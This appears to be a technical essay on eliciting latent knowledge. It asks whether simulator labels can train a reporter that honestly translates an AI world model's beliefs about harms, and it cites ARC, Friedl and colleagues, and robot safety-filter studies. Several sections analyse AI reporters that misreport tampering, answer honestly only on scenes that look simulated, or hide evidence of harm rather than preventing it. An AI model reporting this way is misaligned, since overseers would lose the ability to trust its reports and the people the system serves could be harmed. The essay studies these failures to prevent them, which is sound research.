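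*Physion* also suggests a way to test a trained reporter on misleading scenes kept out of its training set. Bear and colleagues note that a model that isn't fooled where people are must be using different information or a different strategy. Some of their models received the exact positions of simulated particles instead of video, and on the misleading clips their predictions were uncorrelated with people's. Shared mistakes are harder to interpret, because a reporter can make them without having learned to copy people. Across all the clips, the more accurate models tended to make more human-like errors, even though the contact labels came from the simulator's records and not from human answers.

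The incentive also depends on how carefully the raters look. Participants in *IntPhys 2019* received a dollar to rate 40 clips, which took them about seven minutes, and the paper attributes their mistakes to limited attention. If a scene fools only hurried viewers, true labels penalize a reporter that copies them, but a reporter that copies an attentive person, with or without expert help, could still label the scene correctly.

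### ARC's strategies for better labels

Christiano and colleagues face the same difficulty when they try to improve the training data without a simulator. They consider three strategies, all of which take labels from someone who understands more than an ordinary observer, and they find a counterexample to each strategy.

The first proposal is to have a human operator run the SmartVault, try to fool other people, and then label the result. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could find. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9, while the observer checks only 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nothing happened. The operator's label is correct, so a reporter that copies the observer's conclusion is marked wrong.

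The counterexample is a reporter that still uses only human concepts but applies them more thoroughly, checking all hundred weaknesses. It detects every trick an operator could plan, unless the world model misses the trick, in which case the direct translator misses it too. No training example distinguishes the two reporters. Later, the AI may find a plan that corrupts the camera's memory through a transistor effect that no human understands. Of the two, only the direct translator reports this tampering.

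If a random search finds an attack that nobody can explain, a program can still label it correctly, because the simulator state shows that the diamond is gone. This is an advantage over the operator, who would be as surprised as the observer. But the simulator must include the relevant physics, and something must generate the attack. If people planned every trick in the training set, ARC's counterexample still applies, because the thorough human-style reporter matches every label.

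The next strategy uses AI assistants to improve human understanding. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest and help people do science much faster. Even so, gradient descent may learn some things with less compute than any process people can follow. They compare a future version of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a system that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second could take far more compute to train. ARC wants a method that adds little to the compute needed to train the original AI, so human understanding may still fall short when the compute budget runs out. A reporter that reasons as well as possible with the concepts people have by then will match all their labels but miss tampering that relies on anything else.

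Simulator labels make this counterexample much weaker, because nobody has to understand the world model's knowledge to label a scene. But producing the training data is still difficult. The Alignment Research Center objects that a wide range of highly realistic simulations would be prohibitively hard to build, and that a world model trained only on ones that are easier to build would not be competitive with one trained on the real world. Learned simulators might be more realistic, but they have no variable that a programmer has defined as the diamond's position. Someone would have to extract the position from the simulator's latent state, which is the ELK problem again.

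A variation on this strategy trains on judgments of increasing quality. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tells a language model during training how good the oversight is, in the hope that it can later answer as an ideal evaluator would. ARC replied to similar contest entries that the model might instead learn to imitate an evaluator somewhat better than any in the training data, but still fallible. If the labels state which evaluator produced them, the model may learn how the data was produced and behave badly when asked to answer as an evaluator that never existed. Simulator truth could serve as the highest level of quality, so the model would not have to extrapolate to that level inside the simulator, but there would still be no examples of it elsewhere.

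The most ambitious strategy, called imitative generalization, uses gradient descent to search for the change to human beliefs that lets people predict observations best. The counterexample is that the resulting model of the world might have no variables for diamonds or robbers. People could use it to predict the video and still be unable to say whether the diamond was in the room. Christiano and colleagues compare this to aliens giving us the code of a simulation that contains our universe. We could run it, but we would have to work out which parts of the code correspond to ordinary objects.

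The programmer of a hand-built simulator has already worked out how its variables correspond to human concepts. In ARC's Game of Life example, a programmer who knows an object's cell pattern can write a rule that searches the grid for it. But that rule translates the simulator's variables into human terms, while the reporter has to translate the world model's variables, which may be organized quite differently. Correct labels can be used to check the reporter's translation, but they don't make it any simpler to learn.

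*Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center's contest announcement, says ARC suspects that better data alone cannot solve ELK, and that the loss probably has to depend on the model's internal structure as well as its answers. It also tells entrants to expect counterexamples in which the model picks whatever output minimizes the training loss. With simulator labels, that means predicting the labelling program's output. The plain human simulator fails at this once the training set contains enough scenes that mislead people. The direct translator succeeds, but so would any other reporter that predicts the program's output on simulated scenes. Friedl and colleagues prove that even perfect feedback cannot guarantee an honest reporter if training depends only on behaviour.

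## Wrong reporters that still fit perfect simulator labels

Friedl and colleagues prove theorems about a benefit and a limit of perfect feedback. Rewarding true answers also rewards honest ones, but several different reporters can earn the full reward in training, and some of them give false answers later.

### Truth and honesty in a causal diagram

Friedl and colleagues describe training with a causal influence diagram, a Bayes net with added decision and utility nodes. Ordinary nodes represent facts about the environment, decision nodes represent the agent's choices, and utility nodes represent what training rewards. An arrow from one node into a decision node means that the agent knows the first node's value when it chooses.

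The running example is an AI weather reporter. It receives a question and three measurements (temperature, rainfall and wind speed), and its decision is the answer it gives. Sunshine influences the measurements, so arrows run from sunshine to them. But nobody recorded the sunshine, so the developers cannot check answers about it, and no arrow runs from sunshine to the reward.

Suppose the reporter learns that its wind gauge has jammed and always shows "no wind". Friedl and colleagues call this a distributional shift, a change in the probabilities of one or more variables. If the reward depends on the actual wind, the best policy is to ignore the gauge and infer the wind from the other measurements. Friedl and colleagues define an agent as a mapping from every possible shift to a policy. The agent is *robustly capable* if each of those policies earns the highest expected reward available.

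An answer $y$ to a question about a variable $Y$ is truthful if $Y=y$. It is honest if it is the agent's best guess, meaning that

$$\Pr_A(Y=y\mid o)\ \ge\ \Pr_A(Y=y'\mid o)\quad\text{for every other value } y',$$

where $o$ is what the agent observes and $\Pr_A$ comes from the agent's own model of the world. A football referee who trusts linesmen with 99% accuracy will occasionally make an honest call that is false. So will a referee who has perfect linesmen but wrongly believes that someone has bribed them. The trusting referee lacks information, and the suspicious one has a bad model of the world.

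Theorem 4.1 rules out both problems. It requires that the agent's observations determine the answer, so that only one value of $Y$ is possible given what the agent sees. Then there is a level of capability above which the agent's best guess is always correct, and its honest policies are exactly the truthful ones. The proof uses an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt. If an agent never falls more than $\delta$ short of the best expected reward under any shift, its probabilities differ from the true ones by at most some constant $C$ times $\delta$. The correct value $y^*$ has a true probability of 1, so

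$$\Pr_A(Y=y^*\mid o)\ \ge\ 1-C\delta .$$

Once $\delta$ is below $1/(2C)$, the agent gives $y^*$ a probability above one half, and no other value can be its best guess.

The theorem covers almost all diagrams with one decision and one reward, provided that the best policy depends on the environment and the agent's answer does not change anything else that the reward depends on. A harm reporter trained on finished simulator runs easily meets the second condition, because its answer cannot alter a run that is already over. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and the developers use the same variables. This is a strong assumption in the ELK setting, where most of the difficulty lies in translating the world model's variables into human ones.

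Rewarding an agent for true answers encourages honesty even when its observations do not settle the question, because the agent maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer it considers most probable. Friedl and colleagues imagine a referee whose every call goes to an infallible video review after the match. Simulator state can check a reporter's answers in the same way, which is the best theoretical argument for simulator labels.

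### When several goals fit the training data

A reporter that fits every training label can still be wrong when the agent leaves the training distribution. Friedl and colleagues give the example of an AI system trained to judge whether code is correct, using labels from a human engineer that happen to be right every time. The system could learn to predict either correctness or the engineer's verdict. Both earn full reward in training, but they differ on adversarial code whose faults the engineer would miss.

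Lemma 1 generalizes the example. Let $U$ be the training reward and $\tilde U$ some other reward. The lemma has three conditions:

- Under every training distribution, $U$ and $\tilde U$ have the same optimal policies.
- Under some other distribution, every policy that is optimal for $\tilde U$ does very badly by $U$.
- The training strategy may output any agent that is optimal for $U$ in training.

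The strategy may then output an agent that competently pursues $\tilde U$ as soon as conditions change. To prove this, Friedl and colleagues construct an agent that is optimal for $\tilde U$ everywhere. It is also optimal for $U$ in training, so its behavior there gives no grounds for rejecting it.

Theorem 5.1 concerns evaluators that make mistakes. A mistake is learnable if, under some training distribution, the agent's best prediction of the evaluator's answer differs from its best prediction of the truth, which excludes random errors. If there are learnable mistakes, and the diagram meets the conditions on rewards and answers from Theorem 4.1, then every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. This is certain rather than just a risk, because the false answers earn more reward in training.

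Theorem 5.2 covers an evaluator that makes no mistakes in training but is wrong under at least one distribution outside training. It assumes that the agent is rewarded for agreeing with the evaluator's best guess and that the training strategy is indifferent between agents that are optimal in training. Friedl and colleagues apply Lemma 1 to this reward and a reward for giving the true value. Because feedback is perfect in training, the two rewards agree throughout it, so the strategy may output the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

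### A labelling program with no state to read

Friedl and colleagues do not discuss simulators, so applying their theorems to simulator labels goes beyond what they claim. In training, the evaluator is the program that computes $g(s)$. If its rule has a gap, like the maze rule that left out contacts during a push, the program makes learnable mistakes and Theorem 5.1 applies. If the rule has no gaps, the theorem does not apply, because the simulator labels are free of the learnable mistakes that human labelling rarely eliminates completely.

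Theorem 5.2 is harder to apply here because it requires an evaluator that gives wrong answers somewhere outside training. In deployment, the labelling program gives no answers, because there is no state $s$ for it to read. What an evaluation simulator would do there therefore depends on how we define "the evaluator's answer", and there are several possible definitions.

The label of a real scene could mean the answer the rule would give if someone filled in its variables from the real world. If the rule is correct, that answer is true and the evaluation simulator is harmless. The label could also mean what the program would have returned if the scene had come from the simulator, or what the developers would choose if they had to label the scene, probably by asking a person. All three agree on every simulated scene, provided the developers would use the program there.

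A reporter might also model how its training labels were produced, and then receive an input that this process could never have produced. Christiano and colleagues discuss an example with human labels, in which a reporter that predicts the vault operator's labels might encounter an attack that no human could have planned. They suggest the likeliest explanation could be that a more intelligent AI has had the operator killed and now makes the decisions. A reporter that models all its questions as coming from a simulator could have the same problem with a real scene.

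A developer could try to specify the meaning in words by instructing the model to answer as the labelling program would if it could read the state of the real world, much as *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* asks for an ideal evaluator's answers. But simulated scenes cannot show whether the model has understood the instruction this way, because every interpretation leads to the same label.

This question does not affect Lemma 1, which does not mention an evaluator. The lemma applies to any alternative goal that matches the labels in the simulator and leads to bad answers outside it.

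### Reporters that survive

A **simulator-model reporter** treats every scene as if the simulator's rules governed it. It takes the footage and the actions, works out which simulator states could have produced them, and applies the labelling rule to those states. In the notation used earlier for the human simulator,

$$R_{\text{sim-model}}(z)=\Pr_{\text{sim}}\big(g(S)=1\ \big|\ v_1,a,\hat v_2(z)\big),$$

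where the probability comes from the simulator's rules and $S$ is the unknown simulator state. The human simulator computes the same kind of quantity using human beliefs.

Scenes that fool people do not rule out this reporter. In the matched pairs, which have identical footage but different actions, it can tell the scenes apart because it accounts for what each action does in the simulator. It makes mistakes only when the footage and actions leave the outcome uncertain, and the direct translator is then uncertain too, because the world model has no other information. With more scenes from the same simulator, the two reporters would still fit the labels equally well.

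This closely resembles the thorough human-style reporter that Christiano and colleagues call "better inference in the human Bayes net". That reporter misses whatever human concepts leave out. The simulator has a similar gap because people wrote it, and it contains only the objects and causes they thought of and had time to program, so harms that work through anything else go unreported.

The parallel is not exact. A physics engine can have consequences its programmers never foresaw, and a reporter that follows the engine's rules will recognize them. In this respect it is better than a reporter limited to tricks that people could plan. But programmers know far more about the world than they put into a simulator. If a simulated vault has no fire, a simulator-model reporter may find an innocent explanation for smoke that would alarm any human viewer.

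The ELK report's attack on the camera's memory shows the more serious failure. Suppose a plan repeatedly accesses one memory location, which corrupts neighbouring locations until the camera keeps showing an old image of the diamond. The world model has learned about this effect from real-world footage in its training data, but the simulator doesn't include memory chips. Under the simulator's rules, the memory accesses do nothing and the best explanation for the footage is that the diamond is still there, so the reporter calls the plan safe.

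A **switching reporter** uses one rule for scenes that look simulated and another for the rest:

$$R_{\text{switch}}(z)=\begin{cases}T(z) & \text{if the scene looks simulated,}\\ H\big(v_1,a,\hat v_2(z)\big) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $T$ is direct translation and $H$ is human inference, although the rule for real scenes could be something else. The Alignment Research Center expects similar mixtures from another proposal, in which developers train a series of reporters for gradually stronger world models, hoping that an honest reporter needs only a small update at each step. But a stronger model may acquire a new way of predicting the world that at first contributes little to its forecasts, and an honest reporter needs a complete translation for it right away. Copying human judgment for that part may be simpler, which would produce a reporter that is honest about only some of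 the model's knowledge.

The remaining wrong reporter relies on **incidental features of the simulator**. Suppose the program that stages thefts always deletes the diamond's shadow one frame before the diamond. A reporter that looks for the missing shadow gets every label right without representing theft, but real thefts leave no such sign. More simulated data can rule out this reporter, unlike the simulator-model reporter. A developer who notices the shadow can add safe scenes without one, where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. However, the developer has to find each such feature, and a large simulator may have many.

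The table compares these reporters with the direct translator and the human simulator. Its entries apply when the labelling rule is correct and the world model contains the truth in every scene. The column for real scenes that fool people covers only deception that works through causes the simulator includes.

| Reporter | Simulated scene | Ordinary real scene | Real scene that fools people | Real scene with a cause the simulator lacks |
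|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Human simulator | Wrong if the scene would fool people | Correct | Wrong | Wrong if people would miss the harm |
| Simulator-model reporter | Correct | Usually correct | Usually correct | Likely to miss the harm |
| Switching reporter | Correct | Correct | Wrong | Wrong if people would miss the harm |
| Reporter using incidental features | Correct | Unreliable | Unreliable | Unreliable |

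Outside the simulator, the switching reporter in this table behaves exactly like the human simulator. A developer who ends up with it still has the original problem, even though they used a simulator and the reporter's test scores are excellent. The simulator-model reporter is a real improvement because it resists every deception that the simulator can represent.

### "May" is not "will"

Neither Lemma 1 nor Theorem 5.2 gives a probability that training produces a bad reporter. A forum comment, *Strongly disagree that this reward signal is necessary or sufficient*, makes a similar objection to the claim that reinforcement learning yields an honest reporter only if the reward can judge honesty perfectly in every possible situation. Its author asks what rules out the simpler possibility that rewards for honesty are usually correct and the AI learns to connect its world model to its answers.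 The author also doubts that a perfect reward would be enough.

The definition of indifference in Friedl and colleagues supports this objection. A training strategy is indifferent between two agents if, *for all the developers know*, it may output either one, so the theorem is partly about the developers' ignorance. Gradient descent almost certainly favours some networks over others with the same loss. If the developers learned that it favoured direct translators, their strategy would no longer be indifferent and the theorem would not apply to it.

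The paper's summary of its result is broader than the formal statement. According to the summary, no feedback-based strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour can provide certainty, but the proof requires the strategy to be indifferent between agents that behave the same way. These conditions are easy to confuse because a loss that depends only on answers cannot distinguish reporters that give the same answers. But the algorithm that minimizes the loss works on the network's parameters, which differ between those reporters.

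Under ARC's worst-case standard, the method fails because training may produce a wrong reporter that fits the simulator labels perfectly. That possibility doesn't rule out simulator labels for an engineer choosing between them and human labels, because the same theorem applies to human labels, and often the harsher Theorem 5.1 does too. Both ARC and the engineer still need some reason to expect training to produce the direct translator instead of a wrong reporter, and labels cannot provide one.

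### Penalties on complexity, and when switching is cheap

Christiano and colleagues try to favor the correct reporter by penalizing features of how a reporter works, since a penalty can decide between reporters whose answers are equally good. They designed these penalties to rule out the human simulator, which differs from the wrong reporters that still fit perfect simulator labels.

Penalizing complexity might favor the direct translator, since it does not have to contain a whole model of how people reason. Its advantage could be larger if the reporter answers only one question, such as whether a diamond is in the room, because the translator then needs very few concepts.

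The Game of Life example already shows how this can fail, because translating a detailed enough world model takes a longer program than copying people. The simulator's rules, like the human model, have a fixed length, so the simulator-model reporter can also be shorter than a translator. It may not even have to store the rules, because a world model that forecasts simulated footage has already learned much of how the simulator works, and the reporter could reuse that knowledge.

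A complexity penalty probably makes a reporter more likely to rely on incidental features, since "the shadow is missing" is a shorter rule than any translation of "the diamond is gone".

For the switching reporter, the result depends on what the world model already represents. Assume that both it and the direct translator can translate simulated scenes. Let $L_{\text{real}}$ be the extra program length needed to translate real scenes as well, $L_{\text{test}}$ the length of a test for whether a scene is simulated, and $L_{\text{human}}$ the length of a program that predicts human belief. The switching reporter is shorter when

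$$L_{\text{test}}+L_{\text{human}}<L_{\text{real}} .$$

If the world model uses the same variables for a simulated diamond and a real one, $L_{\text{real}}$ is close to zero and the honest reporter is simpler than the wrong one. If it represents the two diamonds quite differently, $L_{\text{real}}$ could be large.

The test probably takes little computation. A world model trained on both kinds of footage has to predict clean rendering in one and sensor noise in the other, so it probably represents which kind of scene it is processing. Predicting what a human believes may also take little extra computation, because the model already has to predict what a guard will notice to forecast whether the guard will raise the alarm. Christiano and colleagues think that a reporter could reuse this knowledge of people, and that it would be almost inevitable if developers trained the reporter and the world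 model together. They also think that preventing the reuse would not be enough, because a reporter could still learn to model people for itself.

Even if a branch that predicts human belief in real scenes would add little to the reporter's length, training on simulator labels alone doesn't reward the reporter for having one. The shortest program might instead apply its translation of simulated scenes everywhere, with unpredictable results where the variables mean something different.

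There are two plausible ways for the human branch to arise. The reporter might start out as a pretrained network that already tends to answer as people would. Training on simulated scenes could then add an exception for those scenes and leave the old behaviour in place everywhere else. Alternatively, the developer might mix simulator labels with human labels for real scenes, which is tempting because the real scenes are the ones that matter. The switching reporter fits both sets. If the human labels contain $m$ learnable mistakes, it even has a lower loss than the direct translator. At 99% confidence each mistake is worth about 6.6 bits, so the condition becomes

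$$L_{\text{test}}+L_{\text{human}}<L_{\text{real}}+6.6\,m .$$

Adding human labels to a simulated dataset can therefore bring back the incentive to copy human judgment, which the simulator was supposed to remove. Using human labels only for real scenes where people are very unlikely to be wrong keeps $m$ small but does not change the other terms.

Christiano and colleagues set aside reporters with arbitrary triggers, such as one that answers correctly except in 2022, when it outputs "banana". They expect ordinary regularization to eliminate these, because the exception makes the program longer without any benefit. This argument does not rule out the switching reporter, because its trigger marks a real difference between two kinds of scene and may make it unnecessary to learn a second translation.

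More capable reporters may not need a special trigger. In an appendix on models that themselves optimize, Christiano and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently powerful model will probably be able to distinguish inputs that could have appeared in training from inputs that could not. If it chooses its answers to achieve a low loss, it may behave pathologically on the second kind. If every labelled scene came from a simulator, the model could easily recognize most real scenes as inputs of that kind.

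### Penalties on computation time

A human simulator has to reason through the scene to answer even a simple question. The world model has already done its own inference, so the direct translator may only need to look up the result. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider penalizing the time the reporter takes to answer.

The counterexample is that human-style inference may be easy on all the training scenes. If the world model is enormous, with $10^{13}$ nodes for instance, translating its state could take longer than reasoning the way a person does. Harder scenes would help only if the world model could solve them. Both reporters would fail on an encrypted message, for example. Christiano and colleagues still find this counterexample much more hopeful than the previous ones, because they cannot rule out a clever dataset on which the direct translator is faster.

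Simulators may be useful for building that dataset, because they can label scenes that no person could work out. A developer could simulate hundreds of objects colliding behind a screen and ask where one ended up. A simulator-model reporter that starts from the footage and the actions would need a long computation to answer, while the direct translator could reuse the world model's computation. This helps only in scenes that the world model can solve, and those are not easy to identify in advance.

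A time penalty doesn't count the switching reporter's human branch if the developer measures time only on labelled scenes, because that branch never runs there. But the penalty in Christiano and colleagues' pseudocode depends on the question, the latent state and the reporter's parameters, not on the label. A developer can therefore also apply it to unlabelled real scenes, where it counts the time the human branch spends on inference. This adds little to the penalty if the reporter only reads a human opinion that the world model has already computed.

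A reporter that relies on fast, shallow cues also does well under this penalty. The penalty should be used with simulated scenes that separate such cues from the harm, or it could select a worse reporter than the one it eliminates.

### Penalties on late-computed variables

A human simulator needs the forecast footage, which is one of the last things that a world model computes. Suppose that a robber steals the diamond behind a fake screen, and the screen rips on camera much later. The direct translator can answer as soon as the model has computed the theft, but the human simulator can't answer until the model has also computed whether the rip reveals the theft. Christiano and colleagues consider penalizing the reporter for both its own computation and all the computation needed to produce the variables it reads.

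A reporter can lower its penalty for computation by stopping as soon as it has a good enough argument for an answer. In one counterexample, a careful robber first tampers with the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. After the tampering, the theft is still uncertain, but it is already clear that people will believe the diamond is safe. A reporter that stops when it can show either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so saves computation but misses the theft.

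Simulator labels remove this shortcut, at least in simulated scenes. A developer can stage the careful robber's plan, and the label will be "stolen". But the labels do not penalize a similar shortcut, which is to stop as soon as the simulator's rules settle the answer. If only people can carry things out of the simulated vault, a reporter can answer "safe" once the world model has established that nobody will enter. In the real vault, one of the actuators might lower the diamond through the floor an hour later. The direct translator has to wait for that part of the forecast, so the penalty favours the reporter that ignores it.

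Entrants to the Alignment Research Center's contest proposed variations on this penalty. Some would let the reporter read only a small, fixed set of the world model's variables for each question. This fails if the model does not store a given fact in a fixed place, for instance because it keeps a running list of claims and adds each one wherever there is room. The reporter must then be able to choose what it reads, which makes the stopping shortcut available again. Other entrants would hide a random selection of variables, hoping that some reporters would see enough to translate honestly but not enough to predict human belief. If predicting belief requires fewer variables than honest translation, nearly every reporter that sees enough to translate honestly will also see enough to copy human judgment.

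### Comparing answers across scenes

Christiano and colleagues also consider penalizing reporters whose answers form a suspicious pattern across many scenes. One of their examples is a good test for the simulator-model reporter because it uses the memory attack. In this example, a robber will take the diamond unless the vault's AI system prevents it. Normally, the system has a 1% chance of protecting the diamond and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that the diamond only appears safe.

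For plans that repeatedly access one location in memory, the world model has learned to predict a 49% chance of tampering, so it forecasts a safe-looking diamond about half the time. People can see the memory accesses but do not know that they matter, so they still put the chance of tampering at 1%. When the diamond looks safe, a human simulator therefore divides the probability equally between protection and tampering. Across all such plans, it reports each about 25% of the time and almost never both, whereas independent reports would coincide about 6% of the time. The direct translator reports tampering in 49% of cases and protection in 1%, without this strong negative correlation.

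A simulator-model reporter shows the same pattern if its simulator has no memory corruption and gives protection and tampering the same 1% chances. Safe-looking diamonds are far more common than its rules predict, and it divides the surplus between protection and tampering, the only explanations available. The check needs no labels, so a developer can run it on real-world forecasts, for which simulator labels are unavailable. Of the penalties that Christiano and colleagues discuss, this one seems the most useful addition to a simulator. It is not decisive, because protection and tampering could be negatively correlated in reality, for example if the system only has the resources for one of them.

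A bad reporter could also learn to pass the check. It would have to find the pairs of answers that look suspicious and adjust them in the opposite direction, which requires identifying where its simplified rules go wrong. Running the full world model many times could take more computation than honest translation. But a model only twice the size of the human one might reveal enough of the errors, and running it would take trivial computation compared with a world model $10^{12}$ times larger. Christiano and colleagues consider this argument far from conclusive, and they leave open whether some consistency check could make honesty the policy that needs the least computation.

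If they had to act with little preparation, they would train many reporters under different combinations of penalties and treat a plan as dangerous if any of them reported tampering. This uses simulator labels sensibly, because a simulator-model reporter and a human simulator miss different things. The simulator-model reporter might miss smoke in the vault that the human simulator would report, while the human simulator might miss a staged theft behind a perfect screen that the simulator-model reporter would catch. Neither would catch the memory attack, so the ensemble still needs at least one reporter that reads the tampering from the world model itself.

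## Whether the reporter's input contains the harm

The comparison of wrong reporters relied on the assumption that the world model contained the truth in every scene. Without that assumption, a reporter can miss a harm because the latent state holds no trace of it, and even the direct translator can't report it. From the outside, this looks the same as misreporting, since in both cases the reporter outputs "safe" and the harm happens. But better labels and penalties can help only if the latent state contains information about the harm; otherwise, the developer has to change the sensors or the world model.

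### Accurate forecasts without knowledge of the harm

Christiano and colleagues' inference that the SmartVault's world model represents the tampering depends on the fact that tampering changes the footage. The inference fails for a harm that affects no observation. If a colourless gas fills the vault and the only sensor is a camera, a model can forecast every frame correctly without representing the gas.

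Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, prove that nothing computed from the latent state can make up for such a loss. Their example has a state with two coordinates, of which the encoder keeps only $x_1$. In its simplest form,

$$\dot x_1=u,\qquad \dot x_2=-a\,x_2,\qquad h=(1-x_1)-\ell x_2,$$

where $u$ is the control input and the system is safe as long as $h\ge 0$. If $a$ is negative, the hidden coordinate grows exponentially. Take $a=-1$, $\ell=1$ and a controller that does nothing, and start two runs at $x_1=0$, one with $x_2=0$ and the other with $x_2=0.01$. In the first run $h$ stays at 1 forever. In the second it equals $1-0.01e^{t}$, which drops below zero after about 4.6 units of time and keeps falling.

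The latent state is zero throughout both runs, so a world model that predicts zero is exactly right in both. Any reporter that reads only latent states and actions must give the two runs the same answer. A simulator would label both runs correctly, but training on those labels could not teach the reporter to tell them apart.

The impossibility requires a hidden variable that is invisible, unstable and able to make things worse without limit. If the hidden variable stays within bounds, a filter can remain safe by keeping a margin. Mootz and colleagues measure the margin with the *fiber defect*. A fiber is the set of all states that the encoder maps to one latent value $z$, and the defect is the furthest that true safety can fall below its value at a chosen reference state $x_z$ on the fiber:

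$$D(z)=\sup_{x}\,\big(h(x_z)-h(x)\big),$$

where $x$ ranges over the states on the fiber that the system can reach. Suppose that $x_2$ in the example can only lie between 0 and 0.3. With $x_2=0$ as the reference, the defect is 0.3, so the filter has to keep $x_1$ below 0.7 instead of 1. It is then safe, but it refuses many states that would have been fine.

Information about a harm can fail to reach the reporter because the sensors don't pick it up or because the encoder discards it. A new encoder can recover only what the old encoder discarded, such as the block in the maze study by Mootz and colleagues.

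### Hot wax and a colour camera

Both problems have occurred in robots. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* (an earlier title of their study of heated wax and poured rice), tested safety filters when the camera cannot see the danger. They distinguish an *estimation gap*, in which the observations do not show whether the situation is safe now, from a *prediction gap*, in which the model can detect a failure once it has happened but cannot predict it.

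In one test with a true simulator label, a simulated vehicle drives onto a hot plate. The program stores the vehicle's heat on a scale from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.8 counts as a failure. The vehicle gets brighter in simulated infrared images as it warms up, but in colour images it looks burnt only after it has left the plate. A filter trained on both kinds of image learned to accelerate off the plate before the vehicle overheated, while one trained on colour images alone learned to stay on the plate, where the damage never becomes visible.

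The labels were correct and involved no human judgment, but the filter still prevented evidence of the harm rather than the harm itself. This outcome is similar to that of the SmartVault's search for good-looking footage.

The wax task repeats this on a real robot arm, which holds a pan of wax over a hot plate. The labels come from an infrared camera, a privileged sensor that stands in for simulator state. Its readings are noisier than simulator state, but perfect temperature readings would not have made the colour images more informative.

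Kim and colleagues recorded 180 runs in which a person moved the pan up and down by remote control. They trained three world models on these runs and tested a filter built on each model in 20 trials. The controller held the pan in place, so the filter had to take over and lift it. The last column gives the wax's infrared brightness when the filter took over, against a limit of 0.75.

| Input when deployed | Images the model learned to reconstruct | Pan lifted | Brightness at intervention |
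|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Colour | 15% | 0.587 ± 0.303 |
| Colour and infrared | Colour and infrared | 100% | 0.695 ± 0.073 |
| Colour | Colour and infrared | 100% | 0.522 ± 0.208 |

The colour-only filter lifted the pan off the heat in 3 of 20 trials (15%). With so few trials, the true lift rate could be anywhere from 4% to 39%, but even 39% is far below the other two rates.

### Checking the input before training a reporter

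A developer can look for an estimation gap before training any reporter by measuring the mutual information between the observations $X$ and the safety label $Y$. Divided by the uncertainty in the label, it is

$$\frac{I(Y;X)}{H(Y)}=1-\frac{H(Y\mid X)}{H(Y)},$$

where $H(Y)$ is the entropy of the label and $H(Y\mid X)$ is the entropy that remains once the observation is known. A value of 0 means that the observation says nothing about the label, and 1 means that it settles the matter. In the wax task, the value was 0.221 for colour images and 0.801 for infrared.

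Accuracy is less revealing than normalized mutual information because a classifier can score well by choosing the more common label whenever it is unsure, which barely reduces uncertainty about the label. For the simulated vehicle, a classifier reached 86% accuracy from colour images and 98% from infrared, but the normalized mutual information was 0.182 for colour and 0.909 for infrared.

Nobody can compute the mutual information for images directly, so Kim and colleagues train a linear classifier on the output of the frozen image encoder and substitute its cross-entropy for $H(Y\mid X)$. This gives a lower bound on the mutual information, so a high value is good evidence that the images contain the harm. A low value is harder to interpret, because the encoder may have discarded information about the harm, or a linear classifier may be too simple to find it. The figures for wax also come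 from only four test runs. With a simulator, the developer could generate thousands of runs. They could also repeat the measurement with a stronger classifier trained directly on the images to find out which explanation is right.

### Training the world model on what the camera cannot see

The filter in the last row of the wax table received only colour images when it ran, yet surprisingly it still lifted the pan every time. During training, its world model had to reconstruct infrared images from colour ones. This training could not add any information to the colour images, and the normalized mutual information stayed low, at 0.15. But the model forecast safe and unsafe outcomes nearly as well as the one that received infrared, with an F1 score (a measure of classification quality with a maximum of 1) of 0.943 against 0.986.

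Kim and colleagues suggest that the model learned how actions change the risk. Lifting a pan makes overheating less likely whatever its current temperature, so the filter could learn what to do without information about how hot the wax was. But it still could not determine when to act, and it intervened earlier and at much more variable temperatures than the filter with infrared input.

A harm reporter has to say whether the wax will overheat within the next minute, so it needs to know the current temperature. Infrared training might be enough if the reporter only had to rank "lift the pan" above "leave the pan".

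Training targets can also help a model keep information that its sensors picked up. *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports simulated tests in which a robot finger pushes objects that look identical but differ in mass, drag and stiffness. A network trained directly on the sensor streams recovered stiffness with an $R^2$ of 0.78, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. The readout from a world model that received the touch signal but did not have to predict it scored −0.01. The score rose to 0.50 when the model also had to predict touch, and even a model that received only images reached 0.43 if it had to predict touch.

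The result was starker in recordings from a real robot. Force was easy to read from an untrained encoder, with a score of 0.91. The score fell to −0.16 after training without force as a target, but was 0.88 after training with it. World-model training without that target had apparently discarded force information that the untrained encoder preserved.

A simulator can supply such targets for any variable it stores. *PIGDreamer* (2025) also trains a second, privileged world model on the full simulator state and aligns the ordinary world model's representations with it. Only the ordinary model runs after deployment. This can teach an encoder to extract faint clues from the observations, but it cannot help where the observations contain none.

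Tan and colleagues trained one model with extra targets derived from drag, after which a simple readout of its latent state recovered drag almost perfectly for objects gliding freely. But the same model wrongly forecast that objects with more drag would glide further. A reporter using this latent state could therefore answer questions about drag correctly while the planner relied on forecasts that contradicted those answers. For ELK, this means that adding a fact to the latent state does not ensure that the model uses it to predict.

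### Rice in an opaque bottle

The rice task shows a prediction gap. A robot tilts an opaque bottle that may be full or empty, and the colour camera detects rice only once it lands on the table. Here the camera supplies the label, and the privileged information is touch, which can reveal whether the bottle is full.

The model with touch and the colour-only model had almost the same overall F1 scores for forecasting spills, at 0.991 and 0.988. Most cases were easy. Where the two disagreed, the model with touch was correct in about three quarters of cases, and the colour-only model often forecast a safe outcome for a pour that spilled.

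Kim and colleagues used conformal calibration to change the threshold at which the filter refuses a pour, without changing the world models. They collected 50 pours that ended in a spill and recorded the highest spill probability the model had forecast for each. They wanted to accept at most 12% of spills, so they set the threshold at the sixth-lowest of the 50 values. If a new spill is statistically interchangeable with the recorded ones, the chance that its highest forecast probability falls below the threshold is at most $6/51$, or just under 12%.

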